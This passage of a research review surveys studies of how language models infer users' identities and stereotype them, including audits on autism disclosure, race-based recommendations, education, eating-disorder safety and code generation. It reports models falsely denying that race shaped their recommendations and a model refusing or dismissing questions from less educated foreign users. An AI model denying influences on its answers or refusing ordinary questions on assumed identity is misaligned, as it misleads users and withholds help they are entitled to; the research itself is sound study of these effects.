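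However, the internal measures may not show what the model assumes, and they sometimes contradict each other. For Asian users who discussed Hispanic topics, Llama's probe predicted "Asian" 99% of the time, while surprisal favoured "Hispanic" 84% of the time. For White users who discussed Asian topics, the probe tended to predict "Asian", while surprisal always favoured "White". Gemma's age probe is also hard to take literally. After neutral conversations with users who had given no age, it predicted "child" every time, yet almost none of the model's answers to indirect questions mentioned children.

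A probe trained on greetings may work badly on other text. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind on stated identities for three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on new messages with stated identities, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations. For the real conversations, the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user counted as correct. Probes trained on real conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same test. The conflict conversations fall between the two tests, since they open with a stated identity but consist mostly of other material.

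To test whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, researchers can change the model's internal activity and check whether its answers change. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* applies this test to film recommendations. The further a user's cues moved a model's internal activity, the further its recommendations tended to move, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the activity linked to gender cues from Mistral 7B cut the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 percentage points and left the share of race-stereotyped films nearly unchanged. However, the method was not reliable, because the targeted kind of film became significantly less common in only seven of 18 settings. Steering the models in the conflict experiment towards the user's stated identity also changed their answers, so the activity that probes read can affect what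 users see.

These interventions still do not establish that the model makes an assumption about the user. The cues to a user's gender are also topics, which may influence the answer on their own. If Gemma writes a story about a man's hobby of clothing design and makes the main character a woman, it may be failing to use what he said when he introduced himself, or it may be repeating a common association between women and clothing design. The user gets the wrong pronoun either way, but making better use of his introduction would fix only the first problem.

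### How far the results extend

The simulated users are extreme, since few real people state their gender once and then mention six things in a row that are stereotyped for another gender. How much those topics should count depends on how much more common they are in one group than in the other. If men and women are equally common among users, and "I am a man" is 1,000 times more likely to come from a man than from a woman, the statement alone makes the odds 1,000 to 1 that the user is a man. If each topic is also twice as common among women, and the topics are independent, six of them multiply the odds that the user is a woman by 64. An ideal reasoner would still be 94% sure that the user is a man. If each topic is three times as common among women, the factor is 729 and the probability falls to 58%. The experiment did not measure how common its items are in each group, so it cannot show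 exactly how far the models departed from Bayes' rule. It also always put the statement of gender first, and a user who corrects an assistant after it has made a mistake might have more or less success.

Real conversations usually reveal less about a user's group than controlled ones do. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used about 34,500 conversations whose participants had reported their own age, gender, ethnicity and other traits. Kimi K2.6, a large model released in 2026, tried to identify seven traits from a subset of these conversations, and did better than always guessing the most common group for only two, gender and proficiency in English. When the researchers added questions about what salary to ask for, three much smaller models' average recommendations differed by at most $571 between the most distinct groups, but by up to $20,000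 between individual conversations. The topic of a conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did. The study did not test contradicted stereotypes, but its results suggest that templates packed with cues exaggerate how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

The stereotypes are also largely American, and finding no effect from them is weak evidence that a model is safe. A model unaffected by the 404 items might still be influenced by other stereotypes, including those about groups the experiment left out, such as disabled people or members of a religion.

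The three models date from 2024, and apparently no published test has examined how a 2026 frontier model responds when a user's stated identity contradicts the stereotype associated with their topics. Among the closest tests, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) covers GPT-5.2, but it compares how the model's answers change when a name, a dialect, earlier dialogue or an explicit statement conveys the user's race. It is therefore unknown whether the best current assistants would still treat the man interested in clothing design as a woman.

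### Assistants that hear the user's voice

A spoken request can reveal the user's age and gender even if the user mentions neither. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models that take speech as input, including Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral. The users never contradict a stereotype, so the study tests only whether models make stereotyped assumptions and act on them. Unlike most studies, it separates adaptation that the request calls for from unrequested stereotyping.

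The researchers measured requested adaptation by telling the models to tailor their answers to the speaker's voice. In one task, a speaker asked for a watch and the model chose between the men's and women's versions of the same product. In another, the model answered a general question in a style suited to either a child or an adult. The researchers measured stereotyping without that instruction, by playing the model a short remark and having it choose a continuation that either fitted or contradicted a stereotype about the speaker's age or gender. An unbiased model would pick each about half the time. The researchers repeated both tests with the speaker's age or gender written in the prompt, and with text in place of speech, to find out whether the models had failed to detect the trait or had detected it but not used it.

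The models adapted poorly when they had only the speaker's voice to go on, even when told to adapt. They chose the male version for men only 26% to 51% of the time, no better than chance, although most of them could identify a man's voice when asked. When the prompt stated the speaker's gender, they chose it between 75% and nearly 100% of the time. Voxtral recognized adult voices 92% of the time, but gave adults an adult-style answer only 17% of the time when told to match its style to the speaker. The researchers suggest that training for speech favours a conversational style closer to the one they had defined for children.

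Stating the speaker's age in the prompt improved requested adaptation but also increased stereotyping. For older speakers, the models chose the stereotyped continuation 44% to 60% of the time from the voice alone and 54% to 85% of the time once the prompt gave the speaker's age. Qwen3-Omni rose from 53% to 85%. It could recognize older voices well, so its balanced voice-only result was not due to a failure to detect age. Voxtral rose from 49% to 76%, but it had recognized only 13% of older voices, so its balanced voice-only result may be largely due to that failure.

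Across models, those that stereotyped less on gender also tended to adapt less when asked. The pattern for age was similar but weaker, and both patterns come from only eight models. Some of the apparent gender stereotyping was not a response to the speaker. MOSS-Audio, for example, chose stereotypically female continuations for 64% of women's remarks, but also for 57% of men's. Text versions of the tests gave similar results, which suggests that most of the bias came from the underlying language models. The voices in these two tests were synthetic, the gender tests covered only men and women, and the age test for stereotyping used only male voices.

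Following the advice to tell an assistant who you are can increase stereotyping. In the conflict experiment, stating an identity made a model less likely to put the user in the wrong group. But in the speech tests, adding a correct written label made stereotypes about that group more likely to affect the answer. An older man who is good with computers may therefore need to state his skill as well as his age.

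## Audits that change only the user's identity

In an identity audit, researchers send a model the same request many times and change only who the user appears to be, for example by adding that he is an older man. If the answers then differ by more than chance, the apparent identity caused the difference. Audits are therefore good evidence that a model assumes something about a group and acts on it. They show less about how a model responds to signs that a user doesn't fit the stereotype, because most audits don't include any. They also can't show which of two answers is better unless the request has a correct answer.

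### Advice for users who say they are autistic

For *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 12 stereotypes about autistic people from earlier research, such as being introverted, obsessive, dangerous, creative or uninterested in romance. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma with two options. In the one for introversion, coworkers invite a tired user out for drinks, and the user asks whether to decline or join them. Six models each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma and then gave advice on the full set. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3.

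Each model answered every variation ten times in each of four conditions, giving about 345,000 answers in total. The user either gave no personal details, disclosed autism, claimed the stereotyped trait ("I have poor social skills") or claimed its opposite. Few audits include the two trait conditions, which check whether a dilemma can detect the stereotype. If a model gives the same advice to users with good and poor social skills, its advice can't show whether it associates autism with poor social skills. Stating the trait or its opposite changed the advice significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, so most dilemmas passed this check.

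Disclosing autism changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations, mostly towards caution. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised users to decline social invitations 74.4% of the time when they disclosed autism and 15.5% when they did not. Across the six models, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. DeepSeek-V3 became nearly four times as likely to recommend the familiar choice, such as a favourite film over a new one. Most models were also more likely to advise autistic users to skip a date or avoid a confrontation. Disclosure had almost no effect in the dilemmas about low intelligence, meanness and honesty.

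Wohn and colleagues express the size of each change as

gap = |P(advice with disclosure) − P(advice without)| / the larger of the two.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku and social invitations, the relative gap is (74.4 − 15.5) / 74.4, or 0.79. Because the gap is relative, a rise from 5% to 10% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 100%, although the second would affect ten times as many users. Averaged over all 12 stereotypes, the gap was 0.25 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the highest of the six models, and 0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

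On average, disclosing autism and stating a stereotyped trait, such as being introverted, had only weakly correlated effects on a model's advice. If disclosure changed the advice because the model associates autism with the trait, both effects should be largest in the same dilemmas. This held for some combinations, with a correlation of 0.55 for Claude 3.5 Haiku on social invitations and 0.60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on familiar choices. But each model's average correlation across the stereotypes was only between 0.01 and 0.33. In the dilemmas about dating and confrontation, disclosure changed the advice, but its effect did not closely match that of the trait.

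Wohn and colleagues suggest that the models may also treat autism as a medical problem that calls for caution, or may tell autistic users what they supposedly want to hear. These explanations are hard to tell apart. For example, the advice to ignore a rude stranger fits a belief that the user is fragile just as well as a belief that the user is dangerous. Noise may also explain some of the weakness in the correlations. With only ten answers per variation and condition, a true rate of 50% can easily come out as 30% or 70%, and random errors of this size pull correlations towards zero. If the explanation is general caution, though, breaking a model's association between autism and introversion would leave much of the cautious advice in place.

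Some change in the advice is reasonable, because people who mention their autism usually want the assistant to consider it. But the 11 autistic people whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether the extra caution was welcome. The audit did not measure what autistic people facing these dilemmas would prefer, so it cannot show how large the change should be. It also made the models choose between two options, so a slight shift towards one can reverse the answer. In an ordinary reply, the same shift might change only the emphasis.

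### Recommendations that follow the user's race

Few users state their identity in every request, so it matters whether hints have the same effect as explicit statements. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues tested this in *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2025). Their simulated American users asked for suggestions of universities, or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some users stated their race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Others mentioned something associated with a group, such as volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities, or wrote with grammatical features of a dialect. A comparison group gave no sign of race. The researchers sent about 120,000 requests to seven models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then used official statistics to find what share of the people in each recommended place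 shared the user's race.

Stating a race other than White raised this share considerably. Mentioning something associated with the group raised it less, but consistently. Dialect had very little effect.

The users who stated their race had invited the models to take it into account, so a change in the recommendations does not by itself show stereotyping. But the new recommendations were often too narrow. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while those suggested by Gemini 1.5 Pro contained more than half.

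Users who only hinted at a race had not asked for this, and the hint could be misleading, since people of any race can volunteer for such an organization. The wording of the recommendations changed too. Even when users had the same concerns about cost and differed only in dialect, the models more often mentioned lenient admissions to Hispanic users and part-time work to Black users. When users stated their race, the models associated Asian users with science and technology programmes and Black users with agricultural ones. The last association may be partly due to several historically Black universities having "Agricultural" in their names.

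White users got similar recommendations whether or not they revealed their race. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the default recommendations already suit White users best, which fits the finding that cues that a user was White did not change film recommendations. Removing every sign of race from a request would therefore prevent this kind of stereotyping but give everyone answers close to those White users receive.

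The researchers also had users ask whether their race had influenced the recommendations. The models usually said yes to non-White users who had stated their race, but said yes at most 7.7% of the time when users had only hinted at it. The table shows the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the models recommended to Black users.

| Model | User gave no sign of race | Model did not admit using race | Model admitted using race |
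|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.1 | 15.1 | 37.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5 | 17.1 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9 | 12.4 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3 | 17.8 | 46.8 |

The denials were wrong on average, since the accompanying recommendations still leaned towards the user's race. But this lean was small compared with the one found when the models admitted that race had an influence. It was even smaller for universities, at no more than two percentage points for Black users and practically zero for GPT-4o mini. An average cannot show which individual denials were false. Asking the model is therefore little help to a user who suspects a stereotype, particularly if they never stated their race.

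### Less accurate answers for less educated users

Unlike requests for recommendations, exam questions have correct answers, so an audit can count a model's errors. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user autobiographies before multiple-choice questions and counted the errors made by GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and the 2024 version of Claude Opus. The autobiographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. There were 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions.

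The best-controlled comparison used four autobiographies that had identical hobbies and very similar wording, and differed only in education and country. The table gives the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

| User | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autobiography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| Highly educated, US | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Highly educated, Iran | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
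| Less educated, US | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Less educated, Iran | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Of the three models, GPT-4 showed no significant effect. Llama 3 became much less accurate with every autobiography, and the one for a highly educated American lowered accuracy almost as much as any other. The drop therefore seems to come mainly from the extra text in the prompt, though it would have looked like bias in an audit that compared only a less educated user's autobiography with no autobiography. Claude Opus did show a group effect, mainly when traits were combined. Highly educated Iranians got no fewer correct answers than highly educated Americans, but less educated Iranians had a rate of correct answers 22 percentage points lower than less educated Americans.

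On the questions about misconceptions, Claude Opus again did worst for the less educated Iranian, falling from 78% to 66%. GPT-4 again showed no significant change, and Llama 3 scored 50% for this user, compared with 44% with no autobiography. Results differed somewhat with other sets of autobiographies. In one, GPT-4's accuracy on science questions fell by two or three points for less educated users from the US, Iran and China, which suggests that education had a small effect and country had none. In a set based on the web pages of real PhD students, Claude Opus was less accurate for Iranians, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences between countries.

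Claude Opus also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreigners, compared with 3.6% when there was no autobiography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. It told one user that a question's terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". When a man from a Russian village asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, it replied that this had nothing to do with the interests he had mentioned and offered to talk about fishing. Asking a question is direct evidence of wanting to know the answer, but the model gave more weight to its assumption about what a man like him would care about.

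Some of the errors apparently came from the model playing a character rather than from judgements about the user. Several answers that Poole-Dayan and colleagues print are in the voice of the person in the autobiography, with remarks about "my village" or a lack of schooling. A model playing a man with little education may answer as if it did not know. The autobiographies made this more likely because many were caricatures written by another model, including one that begins with a Texan named Jimmy who "didn't get much schoolin'". Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the caricatures may exaggerate the results. Real people with little formal education would usually give a model fewer and subtler cues.

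### Less protection for atypical patients

An assistant's answer can be accurate but unsafe for the person who asked. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) took 97 real questions from an online forum about eating disorders. In one typical question, paraphrased here, a user close to a target weight wants to lose 20 pounds in a month. The researchers gave each question to Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6 27B, once on its own and 16 times with a short profile of the user. Each profile mentioned two of three traits: race, gender and body mass index (weight relative to height). Claude graded each answer for seven kinds of harm, giving two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high. An answer's safety score is its share of the 14 possible points.

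Body size made the largest difference. Users with a low body mass index got safer answers than those with a high one. The gap was about 15 percentage points for Gemma and GLM and 25 for Qwen. Women got safer answers than men, and White users got safer answers than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally below five points. The safety of answers to Black and Asian users did not differ significantly. This pattern matches the stereotype that eating disorders affect thin White women, so patients who don't fit it, such as a heavier man with bulimia, get the least protection.

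This audit comes closer than most to including a contrary signal, because every user asked the same questions and those questions contained signs of an eating disorder, such as slang from online groups that promote anorexia. A model that was less careful with heavier users therefore gave those signs less weight when the user's build did not fit the stereotype of someone with an eating disorder.

However, part of the difference may be justified. The profiles gave a goal body mass index as well as a current one, so users in the low group were also aiming for a low weight, which is a warning sign. Losing more weight is also more dangerous for someone who is already thin. Eating disorders are more common among women, so an ideal reasoner might be slightly more cautious with women when a question is ambiguous. The differences by race are harder to justify.

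When the profile openly mentioned an eating disorder, safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points. Users who recognize their problem can partly protect themselves by stating it, but many people with eating disorders do not see their behaviour as an illness. The scores are fairly reliable for such comparisons. A clinician who regraded a sample of answers to questions without profiles chose the same risk level as Claude in 74% of cases. When they disagreed, Claude had usually underestimated the risk.

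### Computer code for different programmers

A model has no reason to consider who is asking when it solves a programming puzzle. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B on 1,055 such puzzles, each presented with a neutral prompt and with 18 descriptions of the programmer. The descriptions combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders (woman, man and non-binary) and two levels of experience.

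Gemini solved 67.6% of the puzzles with the neutral prompt and an average of 66.0% with a description of the user. All 18 descriptions lowered its score, but only the drop of 3.6 percentage points for a junior non-binary Indian programmer was statistically significant. GPT-OSS-120B did better with every description, averaging 41.2% compared with 36.7% with the neutral prompt. It often ran out of space before finishing an answer, and it failed to produce a usable one for 275 puzzles with the neutral prompt but only about 203 with a typical description. That difference is large enough to explain the whole improvement, so the higher scores do not mean that it favoured any group.

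The clearest effect was on the maintainability of Gemini's code, measured by a standard index based on features such as length and complexity. Code for the neutral prompt scored 75.6, compared with 71 to 74 for senior programmers and 66 to 70 for junior programmers. These effects are negligible according to the paper's abstract, but medium or large for all nine junior profiles according to its detailed results. The lower scores may not reflect much difference in quality, since Gemini often added text in the programmer's supposed native language, which could lower the index by making the program longer. The profiles had no significant effect on the maintainability of GPT-OSS-120B's code.

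Nationality and language affected the wording of the answers more visibly than their correctness. About 65% of Gemini's answers contained a greeting associated with a culture, such as "Olá" or "Namaste", and about a third contained at least four words in a language that it associated with the programmer's country. All the prompts were in English, which is some evidence that the user wanted an answer in English. GPT-OSS-120B almost never used such greetings. It mentioned nationality in 70% of its reasoning traces but only 17% of its answers, so a model may consider a trait far more often than users can see.

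These percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Gupta and colleagues tried five ways of describing the programmer and chose the one that made the model mention the programmer's traits most often. A plain line of background information produced few such mentions.

The audits described so far also leave many groups untested. Only Gupta and colleagues included non-binary users, and none of the audits varied age, religion, sexual orientation or physical disability. Most also tested few combinations of traits, although the result for less educated Iranians suggests that an effect may be hard to detect until two traits occur together.

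### How the user's identity reaches the model

Auditors can indicate that a user is a woman through her name, a direct statement or the way she writes. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an audit's conclusions depend on which cue is used. Four of its six cues were a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the user's message or the developer's instructions. The other two were earlier conversations, written either by real people or by a language model. The audit covered ten personas defined by age, gender or race, and 1,666 questions on subjects such as medical care, legal problems, salaries and political issues. Seven models, including Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o mini, produced more than ten million answers.

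An audit's result can depend on how the model learns the user's gender. On one health question, Gemma 3 27B answered "yes" when it had no information about the user. When a line of text described the user's gender in the third person, it answered yes only to the non-binary user. When users stated their own gender, it answered no to all three. When they gave a name, it answered yes only to the man, and when it had an earlier conversation with the user, it answered yes to everyone. A researcher would therefore report that the model disadvantages women after testing only names, but no bias after testing only conversations.

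The six cues produced strongly correlated answers overall, but the differences between groups depended on the cue. Two cues can lead to nearly the same ranking of a model's answers but different conclusions about whether women get worse advice than men. Explicit statements produced the strongest bias. Earlier conversations are the most realistic cue, because they are present whenever a user sends a second message, but no other cue reliably reproduced their effects. Weeber and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions from a single cue.

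Results for dialect conflict even more. Kantharuban and colleagues found that dialect barely affected recommendations, whereas *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* found that dialect and explicit statements had the strongest effects of the cues it compared. The two studies used different tasks. Kantharuban and colleagues also changed mainly grammar, so a fuller imitation of a dialect might have affected their models more.

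How far one can trust each audit's numbers depends partly on how realistically it reveals the user's identity. The autobiographies that Poole-Dayan and colleagues used are much more explicit than what most users reveal, so their largest effects are probably close to the upper limit. The autism audit is more realistic, since some autistic people do tell assistants about their autism when they ask for social advice. It used five wordings of the disclosure but did not test subtler cues. None of these audits can show how often such differences occur in people's real accounts, where the cues are spread over many conversations.

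### Newer models

Most of the models in these audits date from 2024 or 2025. The main exceptions are the three open-weight models in the study of eating disorders. Apparently no large audit covers the flagship models of late 2026.

Informal tests of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 suggest that recent models still hold many stereotypes but do not always apply them to users. When asked to write about characters identified only by name, the models gave José an income of about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000. When users named José and Wei asked for help with a budget, the models assumed that both earned $4,000 a month. In another test, one user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Gemini later estimated that the first user earned roughly ten times as much as the second, but its salary advice to the two differed by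 only about 2%.

Questions of taste gave different results. A user who asked for a book using emojis and exclamation marks was more likely to get romances, while one who asked bluntly was more likely to get science fiction and thrillers. The models also described the first user as probably a woman. However, the style of the request could have affected the choice directly, since a cheerful message may suggest a preference for cheerful books, whoever sends it. These tests were small, but they suggest that recent models may avoid using inferred traits where that would look like discrimination but still use them where it looks like personalization.

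If so, the effect of disclosing autism could persist in newer models. Whether to go to a party is closer to a question of taste than to a salary decision, and caution towards an autistic user can easily be mistaken for consideration. Testing this would require repeating the autism audit on current models.

### The autistic user who enjoys parties

None of these audits tested a user who discloses autism and also says that they enjoy parties. Wohn and colleagues came close, because their models advised users who said they were autistic and, separately, users who claimed the opposite of each stereotyped trait, such as being extroverted. Combining the two statements in one prompt would have added the missing contrary signal. The informative comparison would be

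P(decline | autistic and extroverted) − P(decline | extroverted).

A difference near zero between the combined prompt and one that mentions only extroversion would mean that the model relied on the user's own description instead of the stereotype. Comparing the combined prompt only with the disclosure of autism could hide the stereotype's remaining effect. Suppose a model advised declining 74% of the time when users disclosed only autism, 40% when they added "I am extroverted", and 10% when they mentioned only extroversion. The stereotype would still account for 30 percentage points, even though adding extroversion lowered the rate. A small difference could be reasonable, since an extroverted autistic person might enjoy company and still find a noisy bar exhausting.

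The conflict experiment by Neplenbroek and colleagues measured which group a model assigned the user to, so it does not fill this gap. With an autistic extrovert, the model identifies the group correctly but has to account for the user being an unusual member of it. The 74.4% figure therefore applies to users who have disclosed their autism but haven't said whether they like parties.

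## Comparisons of the assistant's picture with the actual person

An audit can show that disclosing autism changes a model's advice, but not whether the new advice suits the person who asked. To find out, researchers compare the model's assumptions about a user with a record of what that user is like. Some use people's own answers to a survey or personality test as the record, while others write detailed profiles of imaginary users.

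### Demographic profiles and the middle of the group

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and priorities, for each of 1,000 people who had taken it. The models received either no information about the person, a demographic profile (age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status), or a conversation about careers or investing in which the user mentioned such details.

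The main measure is the homogenization rate. This is the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the centre of the person's group than the person's own answers are:

homogenization rate = (number of people with ‖M − C‖ < ‖H − C‖) / (number of people)

M is the model's 55 answers for a person, H is the person's own answers, and C is the median answers of the person's group, such as an age group. The bars denote the straight-line distance between two sets of answers. Replacing the model's answers with those of another random member of the group gives a rate of about 50%, which Zhong and colleagues use as a human baseline.

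In the table, accuracy is the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's own, where 1 is perfect. The dialogue figures are averages across the two topics.

| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, dialogue | Homogenization, profile (%) | Homogenization, dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2 | 71.7 |
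| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8 | 40.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0 | 19.5 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles make most models more accurate on average by sacrificing what is distinctive about each person. But a model that knows only someone's demographics has no individual evidence to ignore, and its best guess is what such people usually say. Suppose answers to a question have a variance of σ² within the group. Always guessing the group's mean gives an average squared error of σ², while guessing a random member's answer gives 2σ². A model that answered like a random member would match the 50% baseline but predict individuals less accurately. Over 55 questions, most people differ from the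 middle of their group in many ways, so an ideal predictor's homogenization rate would probably be close to 100%, and GPT-5.1's rate of 80.8% is not a fault in itself.

The lower rate after a dialogue is not clearly an improvement either. GPT-5 wrote the users' messages from the same demographic profiles, so the conversations contained no real evidence of what the respondents valued. In one of them, a 57-year-old clerk in Serbia asks which short course would raise his pay fastest. After such dialogues, GPT-5.1's answers were further from the middle of the group, but they also fitted the individuals less well than the answers it gave with no information. The instructions also differed, since the model had to give a personalized answer when it had a profile but answer as the user when it had a dialogue.

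The length of the conversation also affected the results in a way that is hard to explain. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate stayed above 80% when the researchers cut the career dialogues to one or three turns, but was 24% with all five. In a further test on 80 real conversations between people and chatbots, three of four models again moved away from the group's centre, but the test did not measure whether their answers fitted those people better.

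The study shows that when an assistant has only a person's profile, it attributes the group's usual values to them, and it gets more wrong the more they differ from the group. Five of the seven models also exaggerated the differences between groups, which accurate prediction would not require. Qwen2.5 7B inflated the differences by about 40%, and it was less accurate with a profile than without one. GPT-5.1 did not inflate them. These results are evidence that the models make assumptions, but the respondents gave no sign that they were atypical, and the models were filling in surveys for people rather than advising them.

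### Whether models know what the group thinks

A model that guesses from demographics should do at least as well as a table of survey results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, built such a table from half the respondents to two surveys. The table's prediction for each person is the most common answer among respondents with the same demographics, or among a broader group if too few match. They compared its predictions for people in the other half with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models.

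On the World Values Survey, the table predicted 38.8% of individual answers correctly, while Sonnet 4.6 predicted 23.6%. Every model was 11 to 22 percentage points worse than the table. On questions about American social attitudes, the best models only matched it. This is a stronger criticism than saying that the models' predictions stay close to the middle of the group, because it shows that the models were often wrong about what is typical.

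Chen and colleagues also found that the models greatly exaggerated how well identity predicts people's views. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. On the typical question, the gap between groups in Sonnet's answers was 2.3 times the actual gap for American attitudes and 2.5 times for world values.

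Some of this exaggeration would occur even with a perfect predictor. If 52% of one group and 48% of another agree with a statement, the best guess for each person is "agree" in the first group and "disagree" in the second, which turns a gap of four points into one of 100. But a perfect predictor would still rank the groups correctly. Sonnet made the wrong group the most extreme in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

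Abstract art provides a clearer test, because groups of people hardly differ in what they see in it. In Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg's *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), 300 people listed words that came to mind when they looked at abstract pictures and inkblots. Other participants, as well as GPT-4o mini and a Llama model, guessed which words members of opposing groups, such as men and women or introverts and extroverts, would choose. The two models then tried to identify the group from the words alone, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

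A group could be identified from its members' own words only 46% to 60% of the time, from participants' guesses about the group 57% to 79% of the time, and from the models' guesses 71% to 99.9% of the time. Participants exaggerated the differences between groups, though the researchers had encouraged this by telling them that research had found some. The models exaggerated the differences much more, which could not have made their predictions accurate because the real differences were close to zero.

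However, the models did not always apply these stereotypes. When Zhao and colleagues told them to take on an identity ("You are a Republican") and describe what they themselves saw, their words revealed the group only 50% to 73% of the time, except for introverts and extroverts. An assistant may therefore have a clear stereotype of a group without applying it to every member. Both models are small and fairly old, and neither was helping a user.

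Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open-weight models predict how people would judge texts, for example how offensive they would find them. Adding a demographic profile moved the predictions closer to the real judgements of majority groups but further from those of minority groups. So a member of a minority group who supplies a profile may get a less accurate prediction than one who doesn't.

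### Models that have evidence about the individual

Judging whether models neglect individuals is easier when the models have more than demographic information about them. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o up to 200 statements of a World Values Survey respondent's views and had it predict the person's other answers. The table compares its accuracy with that of two simple rules.

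| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o, 50 of the person's statements | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5 |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0 |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7 |

The last rule used the person's statements only to find other respondents with similar views, yet it beat GPT-4o by ten points. The statements therefore contained useful information that GPT-4o didn't use. The comparison is a little unfair, since the rule could look up the answers of tens of thousands of other people. But a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters rose from 54% to 74% after training on such data, so a language model can learn to use this kind of evidence. Jiang and colleagues tested models from 2024.

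More recent models have gained little from even more information. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 a person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects, then had it predict the person's responses in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Its accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 when it had only demographics and 0.734 when it had no information about the person. Random answers would score 0.629 and perfect predictions would score 1. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

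The extra answers did help the model tell people apart. The correlation between its predictions and people's real responses rose from 0.145 with demographics alone to 0.197. A model can rank people better without getting closer to their actual answers. If two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4, a model that predicts 3 and 5 ranks them correctly but is one point off for each, the same error as a model that predicts 3 for both.

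Peng and colleagues also found that the predictions based on all 500 answers were about twice as close to those based on demographics as to the real person's responses. They conclude that the model relied heavily on demographics. That may be true, but even an ideal reasoner's predictions would differ somewhat from people's responses, which are partly unpredictable. The study also has no simple rule for comparison, like the one Jiang and colleagues used, so it cannot show how much better a model could have done. Predictions were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views.

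Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, looked at people with unusual personalities. GPT-4 and three small open-weight models read the posts of 125 Facebook users and filled in a personality questionnaire as each of them. On openness to experience, GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.5 on a five-point scale, better than drawing scores at random from the general population. But its average error was 0.2 for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half, and about 1.1 for the least open quarter, which was worse than random scores would have been. Most people in the sample were very open, so GPT-4 did well overall by assuming that everybody was.

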